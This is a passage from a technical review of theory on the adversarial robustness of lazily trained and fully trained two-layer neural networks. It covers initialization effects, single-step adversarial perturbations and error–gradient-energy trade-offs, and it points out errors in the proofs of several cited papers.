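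Hou and colleagues also prove that the same network reaches the best possible rate if training stops early enough. In experiments on synthetic data with one and five input dimensions and on a medical dataset with ten, the adversarial risk first fell and then rose during training. The late rise was drastic in one dimension, but in the other two cases the risk levelled off at a high value. Hou and colleagues leave networks of finite width and dimensions that grow with $n$ to future work.

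## What lazily trained networks inherit from their random initial weights

Most of the tangent-kernel results so far describe models that start from the zero function. An ordinary network starts with random weights, which define a random function $f_0$ that is already steep before training. Lazy training cancels $f_0$ at the training inputs but leaves most of it elsewhere, so a lazily trained network can be fragile even if every label is correct.

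### What training cancels and what it leaves

Lazy training fits the residuals $y - f_0(X)$, where $f_0(X)$ is the vector of initial outputs at the training inputs, so the trained network computes

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K^{-1}\big(y - f_0(X)\big).$$

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, regroup the terms so that the labels appear in only one of them:

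$$f(x) = K(x,X)\,K^{-1}y \;+\; \Big[f_0(x) - K(x,X)\,K^{-1}f_0(X)\Big].$$

The first term is the minimum-norm interpolator, which training would reach if $f_0$ were zero. The bracketed term is the error the same kernel model makes when it is fitted to the values of $f_0$ at the training inputs. This error is zero at every $x_i$ because the model reproduces those values exactly. At other inputs it is zero only if $n$ values are enough to determine $f_0$.

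Training may remove little of the initial function, as a linear example shows. Suppose $f_0(x) = q^\top x$ on unit-norm inputs in 1,000 dimensions, with $\lVert q\rVert = \sqrt{1000} \approx 32$, so that initial outputs are typically around 1. Training on 100 examples removes only the part of $q$ in the span of the inputs, about a tenth of its squared length, and leaves a part with norm 30. Fitting 100 coin-toss labels adds a gradient of norm 10.5, about a third as much.

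For a wide ReLU network with output scaled by $1/\sqrt{k}$, output weights of $\pm 1$ and standard Gaussian hidden weights, the initial output at a unit-norm input has a standard deviation of about 0.71, and the initial gradient has norm $\sqrt{d/2}$, or 22.4 in 1,000 dimensions. By the linearized formulas, training the hidden layer on 100 examples reduces this inherited gradient to about 22.1. Fitting the coin-toss labels adds a component of norm 4.9. More data reduces the inherited gradient further, but a norm of about 16 remains as long as $n$ is proportional to $d$, because half of the squared gradient norm of the initial function $f_0$ comes from its nonlinear part, and a kernel model learns none of that part at such sample sizes.

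Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bracket makes predictions worse on average. If $f_0$ is random with mean zero and the kernel is fixed, the expected test error is the error from a zero start plus the error of learning $f_0$. (With unlimited data, Dohmatob and Bietti find that $f_0$ leaves the average test error unchanged but adds its own gradient energy.)

The formula agreed closely with trained networks. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues fitted ten points of a sine curve with a network that had two hidden layers of 5,000 neurons and large initial weights. The fitted curve oscillated between the points, and the formula reproduced these oscillations. The oscillations come from the high frequencies of $f_0$, which are its steepest part and which a few training points can't determine. The formula also predicted the outputs for 106 Boston houses of a network trained on the prices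 of 400 others. A version of the network whose initial output was zero had a much smaller test error.

### One gradient step flips the prediction

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, turn this inheritance into a theorem about adversarial examples. Their network is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\, \max(w_j^\top x,\, 0), \qquad \lVert x\rVert = 1.$$

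Each $a_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and stays fixed. Each hidden weight vector starts at a standard Gaussian vector $w_{j,0}$, whose length is about $\sqrt{d}$. The lazy regime is the set of networks in which every neuron satisfies $\lVert w_j - w_{j,0}\rVert \le C_0/\sqrt{k}$ for some constant $C_0$.

Fix an input $x$ and a failure probability $\gamma$. With probability at least $1 - \gamma$ over the initial weights, every network in this set changes its prediction after a single gradient step:

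$$\operatorname{sign} f(x + \delta) \neq \operatorname{sign} f(x), \qquad \delta = \eta\,\nabla f(x), \qquad |\eta| = \frac{C_2}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}.$$

The step has length of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the theorem requires a width in the window

$$\max\big\{d^{2.4},\; C_3\log(1/\gamma)\big\} \;\le\; k \;\le\; C_4\exp\big(d^{0.24}\big).$$

The statement does not depend on the labels or the training algorithm, so it also covers adversarial training, which fits the network to perturbed inputs, provided the weights stay within the same distance. It also covers some networks outside the lazy regime, because multiplying all hidden weights of a ReLU network by a positive number does not change the sign of its output. Any rescaled copy of a network in the set is therefore just as easy to attack.

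A corollary bounds from below the robust error, which is the probability that some perturbation within the attacker's budget produces a wrong prediction. For any data distribution on the unit sphere and a budget of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least $1 - 10\gamma$, every network in the set has a robust error of at least 0.9. The factor of 10 comes from Markov's inequality. If the attack fails at each input with probability at most $\gamma$, then it fails on more than a tenth of inputs with probability at most $10\gamma$.

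### The three quantities in the proof

The proof bounds three quantities for all networks in the set at once:

- The output $|f(x)|$ is at most a constant. The initial output is of order 1, and moving the weights changes it by at most $C_0$.
- The gradient norm $\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert$ is at least $\sqrt{d}/4$.
- The gradient changes by much less than $\sqrt{d}$ between $x$ and any point within about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of it.

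A step of length $t$ against the gradient lowers a positive output by at least $t$ times the second quantity minus the third. This bound is of order $t\sqrt{d}$, so a $t$ of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ is enough for the output to cross zero.

The initial gradient is large because about half the neurons are active at $x$. Each active neuron contributes a vector of length $\sqrt{d}/\sqrt{k}$ with a random sign, and $k/2$ such vectors add up to a length of about $\sqrt{d/2}$. The output is a similar sum with the projection $w_j^\top x$, which is of order 1, in place of the vector $w_j$, so it is smaller than the gradient by a factor of order $\sqrt{d}$.

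Training moves the weight vectors of neurons that stay active, which changes the gradient by at most $C_0$. It can also switch other neurons on or off, and each switch adds or removes a whole vector $w_j$. But a neuron can switch only if $w_{j,0}^\top x$ lies within $C_0/\sqrt{k}$ of zero, which is true of at most about $C_0\sqrt{k}$ neurons. For $k = 100{,}000$ and $C_0 = 10$, that is about 3% of the neurons.

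Wang and colleagues treat the switching neurons as if training selected them independently of their weights and output signs. Training could instead select the ones that cancel as much of the gradient as possible. The result still holds, because even the worst selection changes the gradient by only a constant plus a term of order $\sqrt{d}/k^{1/4}$, a total much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$.

The argument grew out of work on untrained networks. In 2020, Amit Daniely and Hadas Shacham proved that gradient descent on the input finds adversarial examples in random ReLU networks where each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one step is enough and allowed widths well above $d$, and Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended this to deeper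 networks. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and covered most other activations. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, covered convolutional networks with a shorter proof that adversarial examples exist, though the proof doesn't give a way to find them.

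### How far the theorem reaches

With the constants left out, no width satisfies both limits for $d = 784$, the size of an MNIST image, because the lower limit is about 9 million neurons and the upper limit is about 140. The upper limit exceeds the lower one only when the dimension is above about 3 million. The constants might shift this considerably, but nobody has worked them out. The upper limit is probably an artefact of the proof, since Montanari and Wu did not need one for untrained networks.

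The constant $C_0$ is a more important restriction. If no neuron moves by more than $C_0/\sqrt{k}$, the parameter vector of the linearized model has norm at most $C_0$. For inputs spread uniformly over the sphere, such a vector can change the output at a typical input by only about $C_0/(2\sqrt{d})$. With $C_0 = 10$ and $d = 784$ this is 0.18, compared with an initial output of around 0.71. Training would leave most predictions unchanged, so the network would be hardly more accurate than chance and a high robust error would be unsurprising.

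On uniform data, the attack length of $1/\sqrt{d}$ isn't specific to lazy training either. As Montanari and Wu recall, any classifier that gives both answers on a sizeable share of such inputs has a decision boundary very close to most of them. When the classes are well separated, however, robust classifiers do exist, and small weight changes can be enough for accurate predictions. The theorem of Wang and colleagues rules out robust classifiers within the lazy regime even in this case.

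### Experiments on two handwritten digits

Wang and colleagues tested this on the zeros and ones of MNIST, with 12,665 training and 2,115 test images. They shrank the images to various sizes between 25 and 784 pixels and used network widths of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. They stopped training as soon as any neuron had moved further than $C_0/\sqrt{k}$, with $C_0$ between 10 and 40. Every network still had a test error below 1%.

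For each test image, they then looked for the smallest gradient step that flipped the prediction. The gradient norm grew roughly as $\sqrt{d}$, and the length of the smallest successful step, relative to the image's norm, fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$. At full image size, these widths are outside the range the theorem covers, at least ignoring constants, so the effect seems to extend well beyond what the proof covers. A larger $C_0$ made the networks harder to attack. This is consistent with the theorem, because its bound on the output grows with $C_0$ and a larger output takes a longer step to cancel.

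In a second set of experiments they trained on adversarial examples and, after every update, moved the weights back to within a distance $V$ of their initial values. They attacked the finished networks with several gradient steps instead of one. The results changed abruptly at two thresholds:

| Fixed | Varied | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $k = 1{,}000$, $V = 0.316$ (so $C_0 = 10$) | image size and attack length | robust below an attack length of about $5/\sqrt{d}$, falling to 0 slightly above it |
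| $d = 784$, attack length 0.2 | width and $V$ | close to 0 for small $V$; completely robust networks once $V$ exceeds about $25/\sqrt{k}$ |

At full image size, the first threshold is a perturbation of 18% of the image's norm, which is clearly perceptible. The theorem predicts how the perturbation's size depends on $d$ but gives little information about how small it is for any particular dataset.

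Training needs only a little extra movement to offset $f_0$. For 1,000 neurons, the second threshold, $25/\sqrt{k}$, is 0.79, less than 3% of the length of an initial weight vector. The total movement over all neurons can then reach 25, which is comparable to the initial gradient norm of about 20 and therefore enough for training to offset $f_0$. These figures are for a single pair of easily distinguished digits, and Wang and colleagues conclude only that robustness "may require going beyond the lazy regime".

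### Starting from zero with paired neurons

Chizat and colleagues remove $f_0$ more simply, by pairing neurons that start with the same hidden weights and opposite output weights. The bracketed term in Zhang and colleagues' formula then disappears, leaving only the minimum-norm interpolator.

Zhang and colleagues show that in deeper networks, duplicating only the last hidden layer makes the contributions of all earlier layers to the kernel vanish. Duplicating the whole network instead leaves the kernel unchanged, so they compute $(h - h')/\sqrt{2}$, where $h$ and $h'$ are two copies with the same initial weights. They also tried this outside the lazy regime, training a network with four hidden layers of 400 neurons on MNIST, and both training and test accuracy passed 90% after one pass through the data. Smaller initial weights also shrink $f_0$, but they can take the network out of the lazy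 regime.

Pairing neurons with opposite output signs is a routine convenience in kernel theory. *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024) calls it a popular trick and then analyzes the network as if all the neurons were independent. This works because the kernel depends only on the squares of the output signs, which are the same whether the signs are independent or come in opposite pairs.

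The lower bound on the gradient in the theorem of Wang and colleagues fails for paired networks. It relies on the vectors $a_j w_{j,0}$ being independent, so that their sum, divided by $\sqrt{k}$, has a length of order $\sqrt{d}$. In a paired network the sum is zero, and the remaining estimates then bound the gradient from above. If $k$ is at least of order $d^2$, no movement within the lazy regime can raise the gradient from zero to above a constant at a given input. A paired network in this regime is therefore not steep, although its outputs may still be too small to keep their sign under attack.

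In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) pair the neurons of a two-layer network and argue that, with enough neurons, some weights close to the initial ones fit the training data robustly. Adversarial training then finds a network with a small robust loss on those data. Wang and colleagues suggest that the assumption behind this may be wrong, and they list the tied output weights among the "potentially unimportant" differences between the two settings. But the tied weights matter, because they remove the steep initial function. The distance that Gao and colleagues allow the weights to move may also grow exponentially with $d$, whereas $C_0$ is a constant. So Wang and colleagues' theorem does not refute the assumption. Their stronger point is that a small robust loss on the training data doesn't guarantee robustness on new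 data.

Pairing, which starts the network from two mirrored halves whose outputs cancel, does not prevent the vulnerability that comes from fitting label noise. Fitting $n$ random binary labels takes a total weight movement of order $\sqrt{n}$, so $C_0$ has to grow with $n$ and the constant bound on the gradient no longer applies. Hou and colleagues study networks with a paired start, and the minimum-norm interpolator is still vulnerable. The guarantee for even activations requires both a paired start and the symmetry of the activation.

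### Average stability under different initializations

The size of the initial weights matters too. *Robustness in deep learning* gives upper bounds for lazily trained ReLU networks with $L$ layers of weights, width $k$ and unit-norm inputs. The bounds concern average stability, the expected response to a random perturbation, divided here by the radius of the perturbation. For a single output and three common initializations they have the following order:

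| Initialization | Variance of the weights | Upper bound on average stability |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | $1/d$ in the first layer, $1/k$ in the others | $\big(\sqrt{L^3k/d}\;e^{-k/L^3} + 1/\sqrt{d}\big)\,2^{-(L-2)/2}$ |
| He | $2/d$ in the first layer, $2/k$ in the others | $\sqrt{L^3k/d}\;e^{-k/L^3} + 1/\sqrt{d}$ |
| NTK | $2/k$, except 1 in the last layer | $\sqrt{L^3k}\;e^{-k/L^3} + 1$ |

As the width grows, each bound rises, then falls and levels off, whereas earlier bounds kept growing like $\sqrt{k}$. Experiments on MNIST with widths from 16 to 16,384 and between 2 and 10 layers showed the same rise and fall in the measured stability. The agreement is only qualitative, since for two layers the formula puts the peak at about four neurons. A rising upper bound doesn't prove that the network becomes less stable, so the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

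In the bounds, depth appears to help robustness under LeCun initialization and hurt it under the other two. The experiments on depth showed the same contrast between LeCun and He initialization, the only two they compared. The LeCun bound improves with depth because a ReLU layer with these weights halves the average squared size of the signal, so each additional layer divides the initial output and its gradient by about $\sqrt{2}$. With ten layers, the last factor in the bound is 1/16. This shrinking doesn't move the decision boundary, so the initial function is no harder to attack.

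None of the three bounds contains the number of examples or the labels. They mostly reflect the network at initialization, and they don't conflict with the attack of Wang and colleagues. Under He initialization, a wide two-layer network starts with a gradient of norm about 1.4 and typical outputs of about $1.4/\sqrt{d}$. A random perturbation of length $\delta$ changes the output by around $\delta/\sqrt{d}$, which is small compared with the output when $\delta$ is well below 1. A perturbation along the gradient changes the output's sign at a length of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 for a full-size MNIST image.

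## Lazy, intermediate and fully trained networks compared on one task

Label noise makes a model steep, and so does the random function that an ordinary network computes before training. Dohmatob and Bietti compare RF models, NTK models and fully trained networks that all learn the same noiseless target from unlimited data, so any difference in their gradients comes from the training regime alone. With unlimited data, label noise would average out anyway. On this task, flatter models have learned less.

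### A quadratic target

The setting comes from Ghorbani and colleagues, who studied only test error. Inputs are standard Gaussian vectors in $\mathbb{R}^d$, with norm about $\sqrt{d}$, and the target is

$$g(x) = x^\top B x - \mathrm{tr}(B),$$

where $B$ is a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. Subtracting the trace gives $g$ mean zero. The width $k$ and the dimension $d$ grow together at a fixed ratio $\rho = k/d$. Ghorbani and colleagues call quadratic functions the most favourable case for the NTK, because at such widths RF models can already learn linear functions, while NTK models learn next to nothing of cubic and higher polynomials.

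Dohmatob and Bietti divide both the test error and the gradient energy by a natural unit:

$$\tilde E(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,(f(x) - g(x))^2}{\mathbb{E}\,g(x)^2}, \qquad \tilde G(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert^2}.$$

The constant function 0 has error 1 and energy 0, and a perfect model has error 0 and energy 1.

With a quadratic activation, every model in the comparison has the form $f(x) = x^\top M x - \mathrm{tr}(M)$ for some symmetric matrix $M$, up to a negligible constant. Its variance is $2\lVert M\rVert_F^2$, and its gradient $2Mx$ has energy $4\lVert M\rVert_F^2$. Hence

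$$\tilde E(f) = \frac{\lVert M - B\rVert_F^2}{\lVert B\rVert_F^2}, \qquad \tilde G(f) = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert B\rVert_F^2}.$$

The regimes differ only in which matrices $M$ they can produce.

### Which matrices each regime can produce

Let the hidden weights $w_j$ be Gaussian with covariance $I/d$, so that each has length about 1 and no direction is preferred. An RF model produces $M = \sum_j v_j w_j w_j^\top$ and can adjust only the $k$ numbers $v_j$. For a target that depends on all directions equally, $B = I$, the neurons are interchangeable and the best fit gives them nearly equal output weights. So $M$ is a multiple of $S = \sum_j w_j w_j^\top$, which is a noisy version of the identity. The share of $\lVert B\rVert_F^2$ that the best multiple captures is

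$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)^2}{d\,\lVert S\rVert_F^2} \approx \frac{k^2}{d\,(k + k^2/d)} = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

For other targets the model still produces little more than a multiple of $S$, so it learns only the part of $B$ that resembles the identity. That part makes up the fraction

$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(B)^2}{d\,\lVert B\rVert_F^2}$$

of $\lVert B\rVert_F^2$. It equals 1 for $B = I$ and only $1/d$ for a rank-one target $B = uu^\top$, which depends on the input through a single direction $u$.

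An NTK model produces $M = \sum_j (w_j b_j^\top + b_j w_j^\top)$ with free vectors $b_j$, so $x^\top M x$ is zero for every $x$ perpendicular to all the hidden weights. For $k < d$, these inputs form a space of dimension $d - k$, and the model can fit all of $B$ except the block that acts within this space. For the rank-one target, that block is $qq^\top$, where $q$ is the part of $u$ perpendicular to the hidden weights. Since $\lVert q\rVert^2 \approx 1 - \rho$, the error is about $(1-\rho)^2$. For $k \ge d$, the hidden weights span the whole space and the NTK model fits any quadratic target perfectly.

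The fully trained network has output weights fixed at 1 and trains its hidden weights and a constant offset, so $M = \sum_j w_j w_j^\top$ can be any positive semidefinite matrix of rank at most $k$. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent with small steps, using each example once, approaches the lowest error such a network can have. They show that wherever the gradient is zero but the error is not minimal, moving in some direction reduces the error. At the optimum, the network keeps only the $k$ largest eigenvalues of $B$ and their eigenvectors.

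In the limit of large $d$, this gives the following formulas, where $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the eigenvalues of $B$ and $(1-\rho)_+$ means $\max(1-\rho, 0)$:

| Regime | Normalized test error $\tilde E$ | Normalized energy $\tilde G$ |
|---|---|---|
| RF | $1 - \beta\rho/(1+\rho)$ | $\beta\rho/(1+\rho)$ |
| NTK, started from zero | $(1-\rho)_+^2(1-\beta) + (1-\rho)_+\beta$ | $1 - \tilde E$ |
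| Fully trained | $1 - \sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2\big/\sum_i \lambda_i^2$ | $\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2\big/\sum_i \lambda_i^2$ |

### Half as many neurons as dimensions

The differences are large at $\rho = 1/2$. The middle row of the next table uses the target from the experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues, who drew the eigenvalues of $B$ from an exponential distribution, so $\beta \approx 1/2$. Each cell lists the test error, then the energy.

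| Target | RF | NTK | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic, $B \propto I$ | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Exponential eigenvalues | 0.83 and 0.17 | 0.38 and 0.62 | 0.03 and 0.97 |
| Rank one, $B = uu^\top$ | 1 and 0 | 1/4 and 3/4 | 0 and 1 |

On the isotropic target, feature learning has no advantage over the NTK because no direction matters more than any other. On the rank-one target, the trained network needs only one neuron, pointing along $u$, while the NTK model needs $d$ neurons for a perfect fit. The RF model learns nothing, and its output is constant.

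The NTK entry for the rank-one target differs from the formula that Dohmatob and Bietti print for the energy,

$$\frac{\rho + \rho^2}{2} + \frac{(\rho - \rho^2)\,\beta}{2} \qquad (\rho \le 1),$$

which would give 3/8. Their proof takes over an expression for the optimal weights that Ghorbani and colleagues use only for $k \ge d$. For narrower models it fits only half of the block of $B$ that links the span of the hidden weights to the directions outside it, although the NTK model can fit that block completely. On the rank-one target, such a half-finished fit would have a test error of 3/8 as well as an energy of 3/8. The least-squares fit has an error of 1/4 and an energy of 3/4. For $B \propto I$ the block in question is zero, so the printed formula is correct there, and the paper's NTK experiments used only this target.

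The RF model does better if its random weights favour the right directions. Dohmatob and Bietti let the hidden weights have any covariance matrix $\Gamma$ whose eigenvalues are all at most of order $1/d$, and measure its alignment with the target by

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(B\Gamma)}{\lVert B\rVert_F\,\lVert\Gamma\rVert_F}.$$

As the number of neurons per dimension grows, the error tends to $1 - \alpha^2$ and the energy to $\alpha^2$. For weights without a preferred direction, $\alpha^2 = \beta$. If $\Gamma$ is proportional to $B$, then $\alpha = 1$ and a wide enough RF model learns the target. For the exponential eigenvalues at $\rho = 1/2$, this choice of $\Gamma$ lowers the error from 0.83 to about 0.5 and raises the energy from 0.17 to about 0.5. But it requires knowing $B$, which the model is supposed to learn.

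### When error and energy add up to 1

In every cell of the table, the two numbers add up to 1. Dohmatob and Bietti present this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. For the RF and NTK models it follows from least squares. With unlimited data and no penalty, the fitted function is the orthogonal projection of the target onto the functions the model can represent, so by Pythagoras

$$\mathbb{E}\,g^2 = \mathbb{E}\,f^2 + \mathbb{E}\,(f - g)^2.$$

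A quadratic form's gradient energy is always twice its variance, so dividing by $\mathbb{E}\,g^2$ gives $\tilde G + \tilde E = 1$. The same identity holds for the trained network because dropping eigenvectors of $B$ is also an orthogonal projection. With a quadratic activation, the identity therefore holds for every target and every ratio $\rho$. It is exact for the NTK model and the optimally trained network. For the RF model, which has no offset, it holds up to terms that vanish as $d$ grows. Dohmatob and Bietti state the identity for the NTK only when $B \propto I$, to keep the presentation simple, but with their printed energy formula it would fail for other targets when $k < d$.

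For RF models with other activations, the sum is 1 only in the limit of many neurons per dimension, although the paper states it for every $\rho$. The energy formula there, for hidden weights without a preferred direction, is

$$\tilde G = \beta\,\frac{\lambda_2^2\,\big(\lambda_2^2\,\psi_1^2 + \psi_2\big)}{\big(2 + \lambda_2^2\,\psi_1\big)^2}, \qquad \lambda_2 = \mathbb{E}\,[\sigma(z)(z^2-1)],$$

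where $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable and $\lambda_2$ measures the quadratic part of the activation (it is not an eigenvalue of $B$ here). The numbers $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ are the limits of $\mathrm{tr}(A^{-1})/d$ and $\mathrm{tr}(A^{-2}D)/d$ for the $k \times k$ matrices

$$A = \big(\mathbb{E}\,\sigma(z)^2 - m^2\big)I + m^2\,WW^\top, \qquad D = \big(\mathbb{E}\,\sigma'(z)^2 - m^2\big)I + m^2\,WW^\top,$$

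in which $m$ is again the average slope of the activation and $W$ has the hidden weights as its rows. The activation must have mean zero, which one can arrange by subtracting a constant.

For $\sigma(t) = t^2 - 1$, the average slope is zero, $\lambda_2 = 2$, $\psi_1 = \rho/2$ and $\psi_2 = \rho$. The formula then reduces to $\beta\rho/(1+\rho)$, which agrees with the direct calculation from $S$. The paper also states a corollary for this activation, which gives $\rho^2/(\rho+2)^2$ for the isotropic target. At $\rho = 1/2$ this is 1/25, whereas the formula gives 1/3. The corollary's proof omits the $\psi_2$ term, and a factor of 2 is lost between the proof and the statement. Both versions tend to 1 as $\rho$ grows, so the error matters only at moderate widths.

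Splitting a function of Gaussian inputs into mutually uncorrelated polynomial parts of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on (its Hermite expansion) shows why the sum can differ from 1. The part of degree $q$ has a gradient energy of $q$ times its variance. An RF model built from ReLU neurons inevitably contains some linear and higher-degree parts along with the quadratic part that fits the target. The linear part has less energy for its variance than the quadratic target does, and the higher-degree parts have more. For the isotropic target at $\rho = 1/2$, the ReLU model has an error of 0.87 and an energy of 0.12, which add up to 0.99. The cosine model, whose parts all have even degree, has an error of 0.68 and an energy of 0.33, which add up to 1.02 before rounding.

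The deviation can be much larger. Dohmatob and Bietti conclude that RF models are always at least as robust as the target, but their formula contradicts this for rapidly oscillating activations. With $\sigma(t) = \cos 3t$ (minus its mean) and 100 neurons per input dimension, an RF model of the isotropic target has an error of 0.50 and an energy of 1.38. Only a small part of this activation is quadratic, so the model needs large output weights to fit half of the target, and these weights also amplify the high-degree parts. With enough neurons, the high-degree parts average out and the energy falls to 1.

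### Flatter models have smaller outputs

When the activation is quadratic and training starts from zero, no regime produces a model steeper than the target, because a projection can't be longer than the vector it projects. The flattest model in the table, the RF model on the rank-one target, has learned nothing, so low energy here doesn't indicate a well-behaved fit.

An energy of 1/3 instead of 1 makes the outputs smaller, but their sign is about as easy to flip. For every matrix $M$, the quadratic form's typical gradient is $\sqrt{2}$ times its typical output (in root mean square). The estimated distance to a sign change is therefore around 0.7 for the target and for every nonzero model in the table. For $d = 450$, that is about 3% of the input's norm.

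The target itself forces a trade-off, but a weaker one than the sum of 1 suggests. By the triangle inequality, $\lVert B\rVert_F \le \lVert M\rVert_F + \lVert B - M\rVert_F$, so

$$\sqrt{\tilde E(f)} + \sqrt{\tilde G(f)} \;\ge\; 1.$$

This holds for every differentiable function of the inputs, not just for quadratic forms, because parts of other degrees only add to the error and the energy. Any model with a small error must be nearly as steep as the target, however one trains it. But the sum can be well below 1, as with the function $g/2$, which has an error of 1/4 and an energy of 1/4. A ridge penalty moves a model in this direction by shrinking its outputs, and Dohmatob and Bietti note that the energy of the RF model falls to zero as the penalty grows.

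The targets also differ in how sensitive the trained network is to a universal perturbation, a single vector added to every input. Gradient energy does not show this difference because it allows a new perturbation direction for each input. Dohmatob and Bietti show that the largest average squared effect of a small universal perturbation is proportional to the largest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x)\nabla f(x)^\top]$, a matrix that equals $4M^2$ for a quadratic form. On the rank-one target, the trained network's gradient always points along $u$ or $-u$, so a universal perturbation is as effective as an individual one by this measure. On the isotropic target at $\rho = 1/2$, the trained network's gradient energy is spread evenly over $d/2$ directions, so a universal perturbation achieves only a fraction $2/d$ of the squared effect of individual ones.

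In Dohmatob's theorems for the noisy setting, memorizing noise makes a model steeper than a nearly flat best predictor by a factor that grows with the number of examples. Here, without noise, there is no such growth, and a wide, well-trained model has the same energy as the target. This holds for the trained network because unlimited data determine the optimum. Srebro and coauthors prove that with finitely many clustered examples, gradient flow can reach fragile two-layer ReLU networks even though robust ones fit the same data.

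### Adding the initial function

To study the intermediate regime, Dohmatob and Bietti give the network random output weights $v_j$ with variance $1/k$, keep them fixed, and linearize in the hidden weights. Before training, the network computes

$$f_0(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j\,(w_j^\top x)^2 = x^\top B_0\,x, \qquad B_0 = \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j\, w_j w_j^\top.$$

Since $\lVert B_0\rVert_F^2$ is about $\sum_j v_j^2 \approx 1$, the initial function has a normalized energy of about $1/\lVert B\rVert_F^2$. Their theorem makes two statements about the network after lazy training, on average over the random weights. Its test error is the same as that of the NTK model started from zero, and its energy is larger by the energy of $f_0$:

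$$\tilde E = \tilde E_{\mathrm{NTK}}, \qquad \tilde G = \tilde G_{\mathrm{NTK}} + \tilde G(f_0).$$

This would be a pure cost in robustness, invisible in the test error.

The experiments used $d = 450$, widths from 10 to 1,500, an isotropic target and a million training examples to approximate unlimited data, with five runs each. In what Dohmatob and Bietti call a small initialization, $B = I/\sqrt{d}$, so $\lVert B\rVert_F = 1$ and initial outputs are about as large as the target's. In their large initialization, $B = I/d$ and initial outputs are about 21 times as large as the target's. They report that the initial function never affected the test error, that the large initialization worsened robustness, and that theory and experiment matched perfectly.

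The two statements of the theorem can't both be true of the complete network. For $k \ge d$ the test error is zero, so the network equals the target at almost every input. It then has the same gradient as the target, so its normalized energy must be 1. But the theorem gives 2 for the small initialization and about 451 for the large one.

The extra energy comes from a step in the proof. Dohmatob and Bietti replace the target $g$ by $g - f_0$ and fit the NTK model to it by least squares, with unlimited data and no penalty. They then calculate the energy of this fitted correction and assign it to the whole network, without adding $f_0$ back. The correction contains a copy of $-f_0$, which raises its energy by about $\tilde G(f_0)$. But the complete network is the sum of $f_0$ and the correction, so $f_0$ and $-f_0$ cancel.

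They cancel completely because a quadratic $f_0$ is itself an NTK function. Up to a common factor, the tangent features of neuron $j$ are $(w_j^\top x)\,x$, and combining them with coefficients $v_j w_j$ gives $v_j(w_j^\top x)^2$. The correction has the matrix $\Pi(B - B_0) = \Pi(B) - B_0$, where $\Pi$ is the projection onto the matrices that the NTK model can produce. Adding $B_0$ back leaves $\Pi(B)$, which is the matrix of the NTK model started from zero, so the error and energy are the same as for that model. A measured energy can match the theorem at $k \ge d$ only if it is the energy of the correction alone, which the experiments presumably recorded.

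The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the extra term. For this activation, the theorem on untrained networks implies about $1/\lVert B\rVert_F^2$, but the last line of its proof implies $\lVert\Gamma\rVert_F^2/\lVert B\rVert_F^2$, which is smaller by a factor of $d$. The direct calculation of $\lVert B_0\rVert_F$ supports the theorem's value, but the smaller value fits the labels "small" and "large" better, because the two settings would then add 1/450 and 1 to the energy.

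### When part of the initial function survives

Dohmatob and Bietti treat the corresponding question for the output layer in an appendix, where they do add $f_0$ back. The output weights start at random values, and training fits a correction to them with a ridge penalty $\lambda$, which stands in for stopping gradient descent after a time of order $1/\lambda$. Without a penalty, the initial weights no longer affect the result, and the network is an ordinary RF model. With an infinite penalty, the network stays untrained. At penalties in between, part of $f_0$ remains and increases both the test error and the energy.

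For the quadratic activation, a penalty $\lambda$ leaves a fraction $\lambda/(2+\lambda)$ of nearly every initial output weight. With $\lambda = 0.5$ this fraction is one fifth, which adds $0.04/\lVert B\rVert_F^2$ to both the normalized error and the normalized energy. Both would rise by 0.04 for one of the two targets in the experiments and by 18 for the other. The two increases are also equal when the hidden layer is trained, because any remainder of $f_0$ is a quadratic form with a random sign, unrelated to the target. So a quadratic network that keeps some of its initial function is both less accurate and steeper. If the remainder contains higher-degree parts, as it can with other activations, the energy rises by more than the error.

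Whether training can completely cancel the initial function $f_0$ depends on the activation and on which layers train. For the ReLU, $\sigma(t) = t\,\sigma'(t)$, so $f_0$ is a combination of the hidden layer's tangent features. The same is true of every activation for which $t\,\sigma'(t)$ is a multiple of $\sigma(t)$. Tanh does not have this property, so if only the hidden layer trains, part of $f_0$ can remain even after an unpenalized fit with unlimited data. Training the output weights too removes this obstacle, because $f_0$ is by definition a combination of the neurons' outputs.

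Cancelling $f_0$ can also move the weights too far for training to count as lazy. In the linearized quadratic network, changing every $w_j$ by $-w_j/2$ cancels $f_0$ exactly, and when $k$ is well below $d$, no much smaller change works. With many neurons per dimension, the smallest change that works is about $\sqrt{d/4k}$ times the total length of the weights, so it is small only when $k$ is much larger than $d$. At widths comparable to the dimension, the calculation therefore describes the linear model, but not necessarily a real network trained on the same task.

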